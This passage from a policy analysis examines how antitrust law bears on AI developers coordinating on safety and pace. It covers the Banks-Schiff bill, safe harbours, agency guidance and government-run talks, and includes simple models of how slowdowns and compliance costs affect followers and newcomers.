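Critics doubt that the companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and try to show how safety talks could proceed in the meantime. According to Lehane, three of the companies had worked together for weeks without an exemption, which partly supports the critics. But the subscribers sued less than a week after the essay appeared, so the legal risk is real. Antitrust law probably does little to prevent general talks about standards. It is a bigger obstacle to coordinated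 pauses and access restrictions, which are also the kinds of cooperation most likely to harm customers.

Schnabel and Crane think it highly unlikely that anyone could abuse the bill. That seems reasonable for sharing information but too confident for agreements to delay. The bill may also reassure developers less than its supporters hope, because the exemption is a defence that a company would have to prove in court after being sued. Congress could reassure developers more by shifting the burden of proof to the plaintiff, but that would make it harder for an excluded newcomer to win.

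### Safe harbours and guidance

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects companies if they meet stated conditions. In Lawfare, Felstead suggests that Congress could add one to existing laws on collaboration or copy the 2015 exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Felstead had earlier listed what such rules might encourage developers to do: test one another's models, report accidents and near misses, share alignment methods, build models together for safety research, pool computing power, and agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold.

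Most of these activities would not restrict entry, and some would make it easier. Felstead notes that pooled computing power would help smaller developers do safety work they could not otherwise afford. If ten developers equally shared the cost of a thorough set of tests that took $20 million to develop, each would pay $2 million. If they shared it in proportion to revenue, a start-up might pay almost nothing. A safe harbour could require members to offer the tests to any developer on the same terms, so that cooperation did not give members an advantage over other developers.

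A pause is harder to protect because it restricts output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) starts from an essay in which Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead warns that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. A safe harbour for pauses would need the same limit as the one in the Banks-Schiff bill, allowing developers to restrain themselves but not to restrain newcomers.

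Regulators could also publish guidance on what they already consider lawful. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies for guidance on AI safety and security. This would help developers cooperate in the least harmful ways, such as reporting accidents, without protecting agreements to restrict output or keep out a competitor.

However, guidance indicates only how the agencies will behave. It does not bind customers or state governments, as Schnabel and Crane pointed out in August, and the subscribers' lawsuit illustrated the problem a few weeks later. Similarly, the agencies issued reassuring guidance on cybersecurity in April 2014, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Guidance may help small developers most, because a large company can pay lawyers to study each proposal, while a start-up may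 decline to take part.

### Talks run by the government

Amodei's first preference was for the government to mediate. Officials could meet each developer separately, ask what restraint it would accept, and then write a rule themselves. The companies would not need to exchange plans or promise each other anything. They could still lobby for the rule they wanted.

The outcome would have to be a law or a regulation with a basis in law, because informal encouragement would not protect the companies. The government could then cover every developer, including those that would never have joined a voluntary pact. It could also invite start-ups to the talks and publish a draft for outsiders to criticise.

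In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and thinks the present contest between a handful of unrestrained companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Government talks would partly answer this concern because public officials would make the decision, though they would still depend on the developers for much of their information.

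Such talks could affect entry more than any private agreement, because a government, unlike companies, can lawfully cap the number of developers. They also need a willing government. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, although he said in September that he would set up an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar".

### How a slowdown affects the followers

The accusation that developers are using safety coordination to keep out competitors is weakest when only the leaders slow down. Suppose the leaders work at half speed and a follower six months behind continues at full speed. The follower gains half a month of progress every month, so it catches up in 12 months. In general, a follower that is L months behind catches up in L/(f − s) months, where s is the leaders' speed and f is the follower's.

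The same formula applies to the wait in Amodei's November plan. If the leaders produce a much stronger model every six months and the wait adds two months to each cycle, their speed falls to 75% of what it was. A three-month wait reduces it to 67%. A follower that was six months behind and did not have to wait would catch up in 24 months with the two-month wait and 18 months with the three-month wait.

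Followers that copy the leaders would take longer to catch up. Suppose a follower gets 40% of its progress from the leaders' published methods and from distillation, and this part slows down with the leaders. If the leaders work at half speed, the follower's speed falls to 80%, and it needs 20 months to catch up instead of 12. A follower that depended entirely on copying would never catch up. If developers prevented distillation, as the Banks-Schiff bill intends, the remaining followers would have to develop more improvements themselves.

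The critics have a stronger case about competition among the leaders themselves. Suppose Anthropic is three months of progress ahead of OpenAI and both agree to work at half speed. OpenAI then needs six months to reach Anthropic's present level instead of three, so Anthropic can sell the better model for twice as long. Each company may also save money on research without fearing that the other will take its customers. An agreement can therefore protect the leader from the other participants, even though it makes all of them more vulnerable to competition from outsiders.

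That exposure makes a leaders-only agreement unstable. Once followers catch up, the leaders have to bring them in, abandon the agreement or find a way to hold them back. Bringing them in makes the agreement harder to keep, as in the repeated game. At that point, cooperation on pace could turn into a campaign to limit the number of developers, even if nobody intended that at the start.

### When every developer has to comply

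If a safety rule binds every developer, followers can't catch up just because the leaders obeyed it, but the cost of complying may keep newcomers out. A $20 million compliance cost would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would make a $5 million run, like the one that produced DeepSeek's V3, five times as expensive.

In the earlier market example, where the price is 100 − Q, a compliance cost of 100 removes many more followers than leaders. If entry costs followers 25, nineteen of them enter, and the compliance cost reduces that to seven. If entry costs leaders 400, four of them enter, and the same compliance cost reduces that to three. If public funding cut the compliance cost to 20, thirteen of the nineteen followers would remain.

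Waiting also costs newcomers more. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has no customers loses $20 million to $30 million in a two-to-three-month wait, while a leader can keep selling its existing models. Resident evaluators create a similar imbalance. Twenty of them would be a small group at Anthropic but would outnumber the staff of a ten-person start-up.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Those accusations are more plausible for such a rule than for the September waiver. The table compares the likely effects of the main proposals.

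| Proposal | Conduct it covers | Developers it would slow | Likely effect on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September waiver | Talks on safety and pace | Those that agreed to slow down | Followers catch up |
| Banks-Schiff bill, sharing information | Warnings and help with security | None directly | Small, though wrongly listed start-ups could suffer |
| Banks-Schiff bill, delays | Agreements to delay or limit AI | Those in the agreement, and perhaps others | Followers catch up, unless members use it against them |
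| Felstead's safe harbours | Joint tests, accident reports, pooled computing power, possibly pauses | None, except during a pause | Easier if newcomers can join |
| Guidance from the agencies | Cooperation they already consider lawful | None | Little |
| Talks run by the government | Whatever the resulting rule covers | Every developer under the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Amodei's November plan | Assessments, tests, evaluators and waiting periods | Every developer under the law | Harder, unless small developers are exempt |

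Congress could avoid much of the harm to newcomers by applying the November plan only above a stated level of capability. A start-up would then pay nothing until its models became dangerous enough to need the tests, and a public laboratory could run the tests at no charge. At the threshold, however, the start-up would face the waiting periods and evaluators all at once, so it might choose to stop just below. Lawmakers could phase in the paperwork and base fees on revenue, but they could not safely phase in the tests, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.
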